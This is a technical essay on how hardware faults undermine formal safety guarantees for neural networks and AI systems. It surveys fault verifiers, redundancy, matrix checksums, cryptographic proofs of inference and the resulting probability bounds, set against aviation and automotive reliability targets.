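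The main example comes from video compression. A function compares a block of pixels with blocks from an earlier frame and returns the most similar one. The programmer specifies that if the inputs are correct, the result must be correct with a probability of at least 99 percent. Comparing one pair of blocks takes 2,564 unreliable operations, and the example's hardware description gives each a one in 10 million chance of failing. If the errors are independent, the probability that B comparisons run without a fault is

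(1 − 10^−7)^(2,564 × B).

This is about 99.5 percent for 20 comparisons and drops below 99 percent at the fortieth. The programmer therefore has to state in advance how many times such a loop can run. Given that limit, the analysis took less than a second for each of six short programs.

Rely's analysis counts a result as reliable only if no fault occurred in the operations that produced it. The bound therefore holds whatever a fault does to the numbers, and for any distribution of inputs. But it is very pessimistic for neural networks, because most faults in them do no harm. A language model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions for each token. To prove in this way that one token is 99 percent likely to be right, a developer would need hardware that gets fewer than one operation in 14 trillion wrong.

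The analysis also assumes that the processor always fetches the right instruction and uses the right memory address, so that only data and arithmetic can go wrong. This excludes control faults like those in NVIDIA's simulations. The proof also depends on the accuracy of the error rates it takes as input. The published rates for AI accelerators would not be enough, because they are not upper limits.

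### Neural networks with flipped weights

To take advantage of harmless faults, a verifier has to work out how each fault affects the network's answer. Zhang and colleagues built a tool, BFAVerifier, that does this for bit flips in stored parameters, which are the weights and the biases (constants that neurons add to their sums).

The fault model has two numbers, m and n. Up to m parameters may change, with at most n flipped bits in each. The network passes if it has the required property for every input in a given range and for every such combination of flips. If it has K parameters of Q bits each, the number of ways to change m of them is

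C(K, m) × (C(Q, 1) + C(Q, 2) + … + C(Q, n))^m,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A network with 1,000 parameters of 8 bits has 8,000 possible single flips. If up to two bits may flip in one parameter, there are 36,000 cases. If this can happen in two parameters at once, there are about 647 million.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs and calculates a score for each of two labels:

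```
h₁ = max(0, −0.7x₁ − 0.3x₂)
h₂ = max(0, 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂)
y₁ = −h₁
y₂ = (6/7)h₁ − (1/7)h₂
```

When both inputs are 1, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1. The scores are 0 and −1/7, so the network chooses the first label. The last weight, −1/7, is stored in 4 bits as −1, in steps of 1/7. A single flip can change it in four ways:

| Flipped bit | Stored pattern | Stored number | Weight | Second score | Chosen label |
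|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1111 | −1 | −0.14 | −0.14 | First |
| Lowest | 1110 | −2 | −0.29 | −0.29 | First |
| Second | 1101 | −3 | −0.43 | −0.43 | First |
| Third | 1011 | −5 | −0.71 | −0.71 | First |
| Sign | 0111 | 7 | 1 | 1 | Second |

Suppose each input can be anywhere between 0.8 and 1, and the network must always output the first label. A simple method is to copy the network for each flip and run an ordinary verifier on every copy. BFAVerifier instead treats the weight as an unknown number in a range, so one calculation can cover several flips.

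The tool separates negative and positive values because a single range from −5 to 7 would be too wide, allowing the second score to be as high as 1. For stored numbers from −5 to −1, h₁ is always 0 and h₂ is between 0.8 and 1, so the second score is at most −0.8/7, or about −0.11. The first score is always 0, which is higher. This one calculation proves that three of the four flips are harmless for every permitted input. It fails for the positive value, 7, because the second score is at least 0.8.

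When a range is too wide to give a proof, the tool cuts it in half and tries each half separately. The bounding step can still raise a false alarm. The range from −5 to −1 includes −4, which no single flip can produce, and in another network a value like that might be the only reason the proof fails. The bounds on the neurons also lose some precision, although BFAVerifier reduces the loss by tracking how each neuron depends on earlier ones.

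If any parameters remain unproved, BFAVerifier runs an exact check. It encodes the inputs, the neurons and the possible flips of these parameters as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each possible flip has an unknown that is 1 if the flip happens and 0 otherwise, and only one of these can be 1. A standard solver then searches for a flip and an input that together make the network choose the wrong label.

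If there is no solution, the property holds for every flip. The small network has one, because turning −1 into 7 makes the second label win when both inputs are 1. The property is false under this fault model, so even a better verifier could not prove it. The owner would have to change the network or protect that weight.

The exact step lets the method settle every case for networks whose activation function replaces negative numbers with 0, but it can take impractically long. The bounding step alone is much faster, since its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network when one parameter can change. For smoother activation functions, BFAVerifier has only the bounding step, so it can prove that some flips are harmless but cannot settle the rest.

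### What the experiments proved

Zhang and colleagues tested 4-bit and 8-bit networks with between 30 and 5,120 hidden neurons. Every test allowed only one parameter to change, by up to one, two or four bit flips. The networks either recognised handwritten digits or advised drones on avoiding other aircraft, and all of them had the required property before any bits flipped.

The range method was much faster than checking every flip separately. For a sample of parameters from the 8-bit digit networks, the bounding step took about 15 GPU-hours, while the separate checks took 488. With 4-bit parameters, the times were 14 and 73 GPU-hours. Depending on the settings, the tool proved about 95 to 99 percent of the sampled parameters safe.

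A guarantee for the whole network requires every parameter to be safe, and the results for complete tasks are much more mixed. Each task in this table combines one network, one range of inputs and one limit on the number of flips:

| Networks | Tasks | Proved | Refuted | Not settled within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 30 to 250 hidden neurons (8-bit, one flip, fixed images) | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
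| Digits, 300 hidden neurons | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| Digits, 500 hidden neurons | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 hidden neurons | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |

The collision-avoidance networks failed most of their tasks even though the bounding step proved between 98 and 99.9 percent of their parameters safe. Each network has about 13,300 parameters, so even at 99.9 percent about 13 might be dangerous, and one dangerous parameter is enough to break the guarantee. The tool proved 13 of the 42 less urgent tasks, in which the other aircraft was far away and the network only had to report that there was no conflict. In the other 123 tasks, another aircraft was approaching, and the tool proved one and refuted 120.

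A refutation is still useful, because it shows that the network's safety depends on the memory that holds its weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting only the parameters that the tool cannot prove safe, which might be as few as 0.01 percent of the total. This would take fewer resources than protecting them all, and the proof would cover the rest.

The larger digit networks seem to tolerate flips better than the small ones, but the tests of networks with thousands of neurons covered only a sample of their parameters. The largest network with published results for complete tasks has 500 hidden neurons, far fewer than a modern language model has.

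BFAVerifier also works only with integer weights. Zhang and colleagues argue that a few bit flips can almost always compromise a floating-point network, so looking for failures makes more sense than attempting a proof. Developers who want a guarantee against bit flips therefore have a strong reason to use integer weights.

### Bounds on small changes to every weight

Other researchers have asked how far a network's weights can move before its answer changes. Weng and colleagues published a method in 2020 that calculates a certified limit on how far the weights can move for a given input. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the method guarantees that the network still gives the right answer even if every weight in a layer moves, as long as none moves by more than that limit.

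This fault model suits small errors that affect many weights at once, such as the errors from storing weights at lower precision. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) cites work that used a certified region of this kind to choose how to round a network's weights and got significantly better results.

Bit flips are a poor match for a certificate that allows all the weights to change slightly, because they change very few weights but can change them a lot. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1 and multiplied by its own weight, and the property holds as long as the sum rises by less than 10. If all the weights can change together, the certificate can only allow each to change by less than 0.01. Flipping the sign bit of one 8-bit weight with a step of 0.01 could increase that weight by 1.28, which would raise the sum by at most 1.28.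 The property would still hold, even though the change is 128 times the certificate's limit.

Developers can also train networks to tolerate changed weights. In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) analysed how such changes affect the gap between a network's scores for different labels, and used the analysis to design a loss function that encourages tolerance during training. A larger gap leaves more room for error, so the resulting network may be easier to certify, but it still needs a proof.

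### A trillion possible flips

Even the simplest of these fault models are difficult to cover for a large AI system. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights stores 1.12 × 10^12 bits, any one of which could flip. There are about 6 × 10^23 possible pairs of flips. A computer that could check a billion cases per second would take 19 minutes to check the single flips and 20 million years to check the pairs.

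Current verifiers are far from able to check even one case for a model of this size. BFAVerifier reduces the number of cases by covering all the bit flips in a weight together, but still analyses the network at least once for each weight. For one digit-recognition network with about 52,000 parameters, the bounding step took 352 seconds, or about 7 milliseconds per parameter. At that speed, 70 billion parameters would take one GPU 15 years. Each analysis would also take longer in a larger network. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the total for a single range of inputs would be about 20 million GPU-years.

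These estimates assume that the verifier considers each weight in turn, but a proof does not always have to. The theorem about error-correcting memory covers any one-bit flip in a word, whatever the data, and Perry's theorem covers every program that passes the type check. Both show that a mechanism corrects or detects the fault, so neither has to predict how a network would behave with the wrong weights. This approach is more promising for a model with billions of weights. It can preserve any guarantee the model had on perfect hardware, but it cannot show that the model was safe to begin with.

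### Faults outside the theorem

BFAVerifier's proofs cover changes to stored parameters and assume that the arithmetic is correct. Suppose that in the small network all the weights are intact and both inputs are 1, but a defective circuit returns 1 for h₁ instead of 0. The scores become −1 and 5/7, so the network chooses the second label. To cover such errors and still prove anything useful, a verifier would need evidence about which wrong values real circuits produce.

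What counts as one fault also matters. A theorem that allows for one wrong number does not cover one broken wire, which can corrupt millions of results. Even if bit flips are rare, a weight that stays in memory for months can accumulate two of them, so operators have to reload or correct the weights before the number of flips exceeds the theorem's limit.

BFAVerifier can suffer faults, but its users can repeat the analysis on other hardware. A check made while the system runs, such as a comparison between two copies of a command, is harder to protect because a fault may affect the comparison or change the command after it has passed. If a single component sends the final command, von Neumann's limit means that the output is no more reliable than that component.

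Finally, the fault model may leave out faults that occur. Zhang and colleagues allowed only one parameter to change because they considered attacks that flip bits in several places difficult and unlikely to succeed. This was reasonable given the evidence in early 2025, but GPUThor has since caused several flips at once, even within a single memory word. A theorem for one changed parameter is still true but does not apply to a machine on which two have changed.

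## How much do redundancy and checking restore?

An operator can check for hardware faults in a large model by running several copies of a calculation and comparing the results, testing the result with arithmetic that takes less computation, or requiring a cryptographic proof. These methods differ greatly in how much computation they need and which faults they miss.

### Three copies and a vote

Suppose three computers do the same calculation and a voter passes on the majority answer. Each computer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that exactly two are wrong is 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three can be the healthy one. The probability that all three are wrong is p³. The vote therefore fails with probability

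3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

This is von Neumann's formula for a voter that never fails. If p is 10^−4, the vote fails with a probability of about 3 × 10^−8, which makes failure about 3,300 times less likely than with a single computer.

Suppose that 1 percent of each computer's failures have a cause that affects all three at once, such as a fault in a shared power supply or a corrupted file of weights that all three loaded. These common-cause failures have a probability of 0.01 × 10^−4, or 10^−6, and voting does not prevent them. A system of three computers is then only about 100 times less likely to fail than a single computer. Using five computers would reduce the probability of failure from independent faults to about 10^−11, but the total would still be about 10^−6.

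The formula overstates the risk of silent failure from random errors, because two wrong computers outvote the third only if they give the same wrong answer, and random errors rarely match. When all three answers differ, the voter can stop instead of passing on an error. A shared cause is more likely to produce matching errors, so shared causes account for an even larger share of silent failures than the formula implies.

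Voting also works badly when a permanent fault makes one of the three computers always wrong. The vote can then fail whenever either of the other two does, which has a probability of about 2 × 10^−4, twice the failure probability of one healthy computer alone. Operators therefore have to find and remove the broken computer even while the other two are still outvoting it.

### Lockstep and Byzantine agreement

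In a lockstep processor, two cores run the same instructions in step and a circuit compares their outputs. A mismatch shows that an error occurred but not which core made it, so the processor has to stop or try again.

Using separate computers adds another problem, because a faulty one may send different messages to different recipients. Suppose computer A must instruct B and C to raise or lower a power plant's output. A is faulty and sends "raise" to B and "lower" to C. When B and C compare messages, B cannot determine whether A sent conflicting instructions or C is misreporting what A sent.

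Byzantine agreement protocols let the healthy computers reach the same decision even when others are faulty. With ordinary messages, they need at least 3f + 1 computers to tolerate f faulty ones, so tolerating a single fault requires four. Digital signatures reduce the number, because one computer can show another the message that a third signed. These protocols allow a faulty computer to behave in any way, including maliciously, but anyone relying on them still needs evidence that no more than f computers will fail together.

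### The seL4 kernel on ordinary multicore chips

The proof of the seL4 kernel assumes that the hardware works. In *Fault Tolerance Through Redundant Execution on COTS Multicores*, Shen, Heiser and Elphinstone (2019) tried to make that assumption safer by running two or three copies of the kernel, drivers and applications on one ordinary processor, each copy on its own core and in its own part of memory.

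Ordinary cores do not stay synchronized closely enough for lockstep, so the copies wait for one another when a program calls the kernel or a device interrupts it. They then compare a short signature made up of an event count and a checksum. The checksum covers changes to important kernel data, requests to the kernel, and any output that a driver adds. A system with two copies has to shut down if their signatures differ. A system with three can drop the faulty copy and continue, provided that all three identify the same copy as faulty.

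The protection requires additional cores and also slows programs substantially. In the faster of two versions, a database server lost 20 to 38 percent of its throughput with two copies and about another 15 percent with three. The stricter version stops every copy at exactly the same instruction so that it can also support programs whose threads compete for the same data. It roughly halved the server's throughput with two copies. Scientific programs in a virtual machine took 2.3 times as long on average, and one took 12 times as long.

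Shen and colleagues flipped random bits in memory while the server ran, and also ran an Arm chip 9 percent above its maximum rated speed. The table shows how many of the resulting errors the cheaper version failed to catch:

| Test | Errors | Missed with two copies | Missed with three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory flips, Intel chip | 2,340 | 19 | 22 |
| Memory flips, Arm chip | 1,000 | 4 | 1 |
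| Memory flips, Arm chip, outgoing network data left out of the comparison | 1,000 | 394 | 309 |
| Arm chip running too fast | 1,000 | 25 | 24 |

The third copy made little difference to detection. Its main benefit is that the system can keep running after an error. Detection depended far more on which data the copies compared. When they didn't compare outgoing data, more than 30 percent of the errors went undetected.

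Most of the remaining gaps involved parts that had no duplicate. Only one copy controls the devices, so data waiting in a device's buffer could change after the copies had agreed on it. An error in the memory that the kernels share could also affect several copies. When the chip ran too fast, the missed errors were reboots and an unresponsive network, and the client received no corrupted data. In a separate test of the stricter version, the system caught all 2,500 errors caused by bit flips in one copy's processor registers. It detected 2,401 because the signatures differed and 99 because the copies failed to synchronise within the time limit.

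The tests also produced events that seL4's proof rules out on working hardware. With three copies on the Intel chip, the kernel itself raised an exception three times, twice because flips had corrupted its instructions. The kernel is designed to halt when this happens, so these errors stayed under control.

The redundancy also sacrifices some assurance. Kevin Elphinstone wrote on the seL4 mailing list, about an earlier version, that the new mechanisms were not verified and that devices without a duplicate were a single point of failure. The trusted base therefore depends less on each core but gains unverified code. This is worthwhile only if the new code fails less often than the hardware it guards against. The Trustworthy Systems group's page, *Trustworthy COTS Hardware*, lists the project as concluded for now but open to revival if there is commercial interest.

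### Checksums for matrix multiplication

Running every language model two or three times would require two or three times as many accelerators. A cheaper method takes advantage of the fact that neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplication. Huang and Abraham (1984), in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations*, proposed adding checksums to the matrices so that the result contains its own check. Take this product:

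```
[1 2]   [5 6]   [19 22]
[3 4] × [7 8] = [43 50]
```

The row sums of the result should be 41 and 93, and the column sums should be 62 and 72. The computer can calculate all four without using the result. The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying the first matrix by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. Likewise, the columns of the first matrix add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying these by the second matrix gives 62 and 72.

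Suppose a fault changes the 50 to 58. The second row now adds up to 101 instead of 93, and the second column to 80 instead of 72. The wrong number must be where that row and column meet. Both sums are 8 too high, so subtracting 8 restores the 50.

A version that checks only the rows can also locate an error. *V-ABFT* (2026), a method for low-precision arithmetic, adds a second sum, in which each number is multiplied by its position. In the second row, this sum should be 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, but with the fault it is 43 + 2 × 58 = 159. The plain sum is wrong by 8 and the weighted sum by 16, so the error is in position 16/8 = 2. The method assumes that each row contains at most one error.

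The check adds proportionally less computation as the matrices grow. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while checking the row sums takes about 50 million simple operations, less than 0.1 percent as many. The practical overhead is higher because the chip also has to read the data and calculate a tolerance.

A checksum calculated from a wrong weight will match the wrong result. If the second matrix holds the weights and a bit flip changes its 8 to 12, the second row of the result becomes 43 and 66, which add up to 109. The new weights have row sums of 11 and 19, and 3 × 11 + 4 × 19 is also 109. To catch the flip, the operator has to calculate the weights' row sums while the weights are known to be correct, and store them safely. Those sums are 11 and 15, which give 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93 and so reveal the error.

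### Why small errors get through

In floating-point arithmetic, the two ways of calculating a sum give slightly different results even on a healthy chip. If one gives 93.2 and the other 92.7, the check needs a tolerance of at least 0.5 to avoid a false alarm. An error that changes 50 to 50.3 may then go unnoticed.

The standard formula for the tolerance multiplies the number of terms in each sum by the rounding error of a single operation. It is valid only if the product is at most 0.01. With 4,096 terms, the product is below 0.001 in 32-bit arithmetic but above 10 in bfloat16, so the formula can't be used with bfloat16, the format in which many language models run.

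Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, instead measured the differences between the sums on a healthy GPU. Khosla used about 80 million rows in bfloat16 to estimate a tolerance that should produce one false alarm per million matrix multiplications. The check then caught 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits (76 percent) and 155 of 200 in sign bits, but none of 600 test errors in the lowest fraction bits. The result for exponent bits fell short of the 90 percent target Khosla had set before collecting any data.

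Checksums did even worse on real defects. As Khosla notes, Ma and colleagues tried them on their 15 defective machines, using 32-bit arithmetic to avoid false alarms, and the checksums flagged no corruption on 14 of them. They attributed this to the errors being small compared with the matrices as a whole. An error can be many times larger than the number it replaces and still be small compared with a sum of thousands of numbers.

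Most errors that fall within the tolerance are probably harmless, but a safety proof would have to account for them, as Murray's certifier accounts for rounding. The tolerance on a row sum does not limit the size of individual errors, because large positive and negative errors can cancel. Integer arithmetic avoids part of this problem because it has no rounding, so the check needs no tolerance and catches any single wrong number.

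Other researchers reduce the overhead by checking less. Huang and colleagues found that later layers of a language model often correct errors made in earlier ones, so they apply checksums only to selected layers. They report recovering most of the lost accuracy with a fraction of the computation needed to check everything, though they count arithmetic operations, not running time. Khosla also describes work by Xie and colleagues that ignores errors unless they would noticeably reduce a model's performance, with a limit of 0.5 percent on lost accuracy. These are sensible ways to preserve average accuracy, but they do not establish a safety property.

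### Range checks

A range check raises an alarm or cuts a number back when the number falls outside its layer's normal range. If a layer's activations stay between −20 and 20 during testing, the program could replace anything above 20 with 20. This limits the effect of a flipped exponent bit that produces 10^38, but it does not detect a change from 5 to −5. A range measured in tests may also be too narrow for an unusual but legitimate input.

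A mathematical limit avoids that problem. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry and the results are added, the total cannot exceed the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the matrix example, the entry 50 comes from the row (3, 4), with length 5, and the column (6, 8), with length 10. The limit is therefore 50, so 58 must be wrong, but a fault that changed 50 to 42 would pass this check.

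*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that this kind of check detects faults about as well as *V-ABFT* in the main layers of ordinary language models, with substantially lower overhead. Checksums were still the better choice for the small router that decides which parts of a mixture-of-experts model process each token.

A monitor can also check the overall pattern of a layer's activations. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes hardware counters that measure features such as how many activations are zero and how widely they spread, and a small classifier that looks for signs of tampering. The classifier detected tampering with 74 to 95 percent accuracy on language models and up to 98 percent on image models. The design would slow inference by about 10 percent and increase energy use by less than 3 percent. Its repair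 step, which moves suspicious weights back towards their layer's usual values, only partly restored the language models.

These detection rates may help an operator who wants early warning, but they are far too low to support a guarantee. A guarantee would also need evidence about faults the tests left out.

### Cryptographic proofs of computation

A cryptographic proof of computation lets a verifier reject a wrong result without trusting the hardware that produced it. The prover, who runs the model, sends the answer with a proof that a particular calculation on particular weights produces it. Checking the proof takes much less work than doing the calculation. If a fault changes the answer, the prover has no valid proof to send.

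The basic idea is close to a checksum, with random numbers added. Someone who knows how ordinary checksums work can choose errors that cancel. In the matrix example, adding 8 to two opposite corners of the result and subtracting 8 from the other two gives

```
[27 14]
[35 58]
```

All four row and column sums are still correct. In the 1970s, the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed weighting the columns with random numbers. Suppose the verifier picks 3 and 10 after receiving the result. The second row should give 43 × 3 + 50 × 10 = 629, and the verifier can compute 629 from the original matrices without multiplying them together. The altered row gives 35 × 3 + 58 × 10 = 685. The alteration passes only if the two random numbers are equal, which happens one time in a billion if the verifier picks each from a billion possible values.

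Proof systems extend this idea to a whole language model. The prover commits to the weights and all the intermediate results by publishing short cryptographic fingerprints that match no other numbers. A hash of these commitments then determines the random numbers, so the prover cannot adapt its errors to them. The verifier has a trusted fingerprint of the correct weights and does not need the weights themselves. The proof fails if a bit flips in a stored weight or a multiplication is wrong.

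The time needed to generate such proofs has fallen quickly. In November 2025, *DiFR* (2025) called them impractical for production use, citing a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. A year later, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion weights, for a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof cost about 6 cents and took 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same version of the model, and about 90 times as long as running a fast 8-bit floating-point version.

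The largest model covered so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's system FlashProve handles it at about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, according to Solberg. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what ordinary software takes to process the same prompt. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one generated token, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the technology mainly as a way for users to confirm which model answered them, but the same proof would expose a hardware error.

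Both systems replace the model's floating-point arithmetic with exact integer arithmetic, so the proof applies to a slightly different model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions in a test text. Its versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and maths. A developer would have to deploy the integer version and test its safety separately. But every healthy machine would compute exactly the same function, which removes the gap between real-number arithmetic and rounded arithmetic that weakens many proofs about neural networks.

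Systems that use less computation check only a random sample of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on a model with 7 billion weights. Song's system also samples, which lets it accept ordinary floating-point results within a tolerance. At its default settings, just under half of the computation can be wrong without the proof failing.

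Checking random samples is a reasonable way to catch a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, because the substitution affects most of the calculation. It is a poor defence against hardware faults. If a reply requires a million equal blocks of computation and one is wrong, 315 random samples, Song's default, have about a 0.03 percent chance of including the wrong one.

With a full proof, users have to trust only the verifier's computer and program, the fingerprint of the weights, and the cryptography. Solberg calculates an error bound of 2^−103 for the proof protocol, so a false result is much more likely to pass because of a bug in the verifier. FlashProve's developers proved the soundness of their protocol in Lean but only tested the programs that implement it. The verifier's hardware can also fail, but the check takes 19 seconds and anyone can repeat it on another machine.

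A proof of this kind shows that the specified model produced the answer, not that the answer is safe. With Sable, a power-grid controller would also have to wait almost two minutes for a proof and its verification, so the method suits advance plans or later audits better than commands that must go out within a second. Any fault that spoils the proof adds to the delay because the prover has to start again.

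Proofs of training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times of up to 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge, on models with up to 13 billion weights. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so a developer could prove only a tiny sample of a training run. Repeating suspicious steps, as ByteDance does to diagnose faulty GPUs, takes far less computation, but the developer has to trust the machines that repeat them.

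### Random, shared and chosen faults

The methods differ most when several copies have the same defect or when an attacker chooses the fault:

| Method | Random fault in one place | Defect shared by all copies | Fault chosen by an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies and a vote | The other two outvote it | Fails if two copies give the same wrong answer | Fails if the attacker can corrupt two copies in the same way, or the voter |
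| Lockstep | Detects it and stops | Fails if both cores make the same error | Fails if the attacker can cause the same error in both cores |
| Byzantine agreement among 3f + 1 computers | Tolerates up to f faulty computers | Fails if more than f have the defect | Holds while the attacker controls at most f |
| Matrix checksums | Catch errors above the tolerance | Can catch them, because the check uses different arithmetic from the product | Miss errors that cancel or stay below the tolerance |
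| Range checks | Catch only abnormal values | Catch only abnormal values | Miss faults that keep values in the normal range |
| Full cryptographic proof | Rejects the wrong result | Rejects it if the verifier works correctly | Rejects it unless the attacker corrupts the verifier or breaks the cryptography |

Rahaman and colleagues write that redundancy fails against chosen bit flips. This is true if all the copies read their weights from one memory, because a single flip then corrupts every copy. The claim is too strong for copies with separate memories. In the Rowhammer experiments on GPUs, the positions of the flips depended on the individual chip, so an attacker might struggle to cause the same error in two chips.

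Operators can make shared defects less likely by using chips of different designs, but differences in rounding can then make healthy copies of a floating-point model disagree. The operator has to either accept small differences, which also hides small errors, or run the model in exact integer arithmetic. A gatekeeper that checks formal proofs avoids this problem because its output is either yes or no. Running its check on three processors of different designs would also take very little computation compared with running the AI system three times.

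## How much assurance is left, in numbers?

Redundancy and checks make silent errors rarer but cannot rule them out. A guarantee about a real machine therefore has to include the probability that the hardware assumption H fails.

### The basic bound

Let V stand for a violation of the safety property. It can happen while the hardware assumption holds or while it does not:

P(V) = P(V and H) + P(V and not H).

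A proof limits the first term. If it shows that the probability of a violation on correctly working hardware is at most δ, the first term is at most δ too. For a proof that rules out violations entirely, δ is 0. The proof provides no information about the second term, but that term cannot be larger than h, the probability that the hardware assumption fails. So

P(V) ≤ δ + h.

Suppose h is one in 10,000 over a year of operation. If δ is one in a million, the bound is 0.000101. A much stronger proof, with a δ of one in a billion, lowers it only to 0.000100001. Once δ is far below h, strengthening the proof further barely lowers the bound.

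The bound is pessimistic because it treats every hardware fault as a violation. Let c be the share of hardware failures that lead to one, or more exactly the probability of a violation given that H has failed. The bound then becomes

P(V) ≤ δ + c × h.

If c is 1 percent and δ is one in a million, the bound in the example falls from 0.000101 to 0.000002.

Evidence about c is scarce. In fault-injection experiments on language models, most single bit flips did no harm, but the experiments measured accuracy and crashes rather than safety. The value of c also depends on the specification. For example, a crash violates the requirement that a controller always send a command in time, but not the requirement that it never send a dangerous one.

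### A billion decisions

Dalrymple and colleagues give a version of the bound for systems that act many times. They offer it in reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately, to show that a guarantee can reflect doubts about its own world model. Suppose a verifier has proved that an AI system meets its specification for n steps, relative to the world model, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

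(1 − ε)^n.

The table shows this lower bound for two values of ε:

| Steps | ε = 10^−9 | ε = 10^−12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| 1 billion | 0.37 | 0.999 |
| 10 billion | 0.00005 | 0.99 |

An ε of one in a billion is a realistic order of magnitude for hardware errors. ByteDance's monitoring detected 514 incidents of silent corruption per billion GPU-hours. If a decision uses eight GPUs for one second, the probability of an incident during that second is 8 × 514 / (3,600 × 10^9), or about 1.1 × 10^−9. At that rate of one decision per second, a thousand eight-GPU machines would make a billion decisions in less than 12 days.

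The 0.37 is a lower bound, and the true probability may be much higher. If only one error in 100 leads to a violation, ε falls to 10^−11 and the bound for a billion decisions rises to 0.99.

The formula also needs the limit ε to apply at each step given that no earlier step went wrong. An average error rate does not guarantee this. Here are three ways in which a machine could have an average error rate of one in a billion:

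| How the errors occur | Chance of a billion decisions without an error |
|---|---|
| Every run of a billion decisions contains exactly one error, at a random point | 0 |
| Every decision has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of an error | 0.37 |
| One machine in 1,000 makes an error every million decisions on average, and the others make none | 0.999 |

The last row is closest to what data centre operators report, since a few defective chips cause most of their silent errors. Most users of such a fleet face a lower risk than the average rate suggests, but the risk is a thousand times higher for anyone served by the defective machine.

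### Sixteen defective accelerators

Meta's rough estimate is that one device in a thousand is defective. If that rate is applied, for illustration, to 16,000 accelerators, about as many as trained Llama 3, the expected number of defective devices is 16. If defects are independent, the probability that there are none is 0.999^16,000, or about one in nine million. A proof that assumes no device in this cluster is defective therefore has a premise that is almost certainly false.

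The weaker premise that at most 30 of the 16,000 devices are defective is much more likely to be true. The probability that it is false is only about 0.06 percent. But the theorem would then have to hold with any 30 devices returning wrong results, which requires redundancy or checks.

Both results depend heavily on the assumption that defects are independent. Suppose instead that the accelerators sit in servers of eight, and that a server's devices are either all defective or all sound. On average, two of the 2,000 servers are bad, so the average number of defective devices is the same as before. The probability of no defective device rises to about 14 percent, but so does the probability of more than 30, because four bad servers contain 32 defective devices.

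An answer from a deployed model usually depends on far fewer devices. A server with eight accelerators has about a 0.8 percent chance of containing a defective one, again assuming that defects occur independently. Hardware with that risk may be acceptable for a chatbot, but it is a poor basis for a guarantee about a power grid.

### Targets for aircraft and cars

Aviation regulators require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret in guidance as about 10^−9 per flight hour or less. The figure comes from accident records. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than 10^−7 such system-caused accidents per flight hour, assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided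 that limit evenly among them. They also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of car electronics, has a similar target. At its strictest level, which typically applies to functions such as steering and braking, random hardware faults should violate a safety goal less than 10^−8 times per hour. The standard also sets a target close to the share c. At the same level, at most 1 percent of the failure rate of safety-related hardware may come from faults that lead directly to a violation.

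In FIT, the unit chip engineers use, these targets are 1 for aircraft and 10 for cars. ByteDance's rate for a single data-centre GPU was 514 FIT, so it could meet the car target only if at most about 2 percent of its silent errors led to a violation. For eight GPUs working together, the limit would be about 0.24 percent. Both limits are optimistic because ByteDance counted only the incidents it detected.

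Both industries set numerical targets for hardware failures but not for software mistakes, which they control through the development process, with stricter reviews and tests for more critical functions. A formal proof can provide better evidence about software mistakes, but engineers still have to meet the hardware target.

### What testing can show

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can confirm such low failure rates for software by testing, because the standard statistical methods would require an impractical amount of it.

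If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that λ is below 10^−9 per hour, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a system with that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it. That run would last about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the test would still take 34 years.

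Past success is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose someone initially treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then sees n uses without a failure. By Bayes' rule, the probability of another n uses without a failure is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about one half when n is large. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest".

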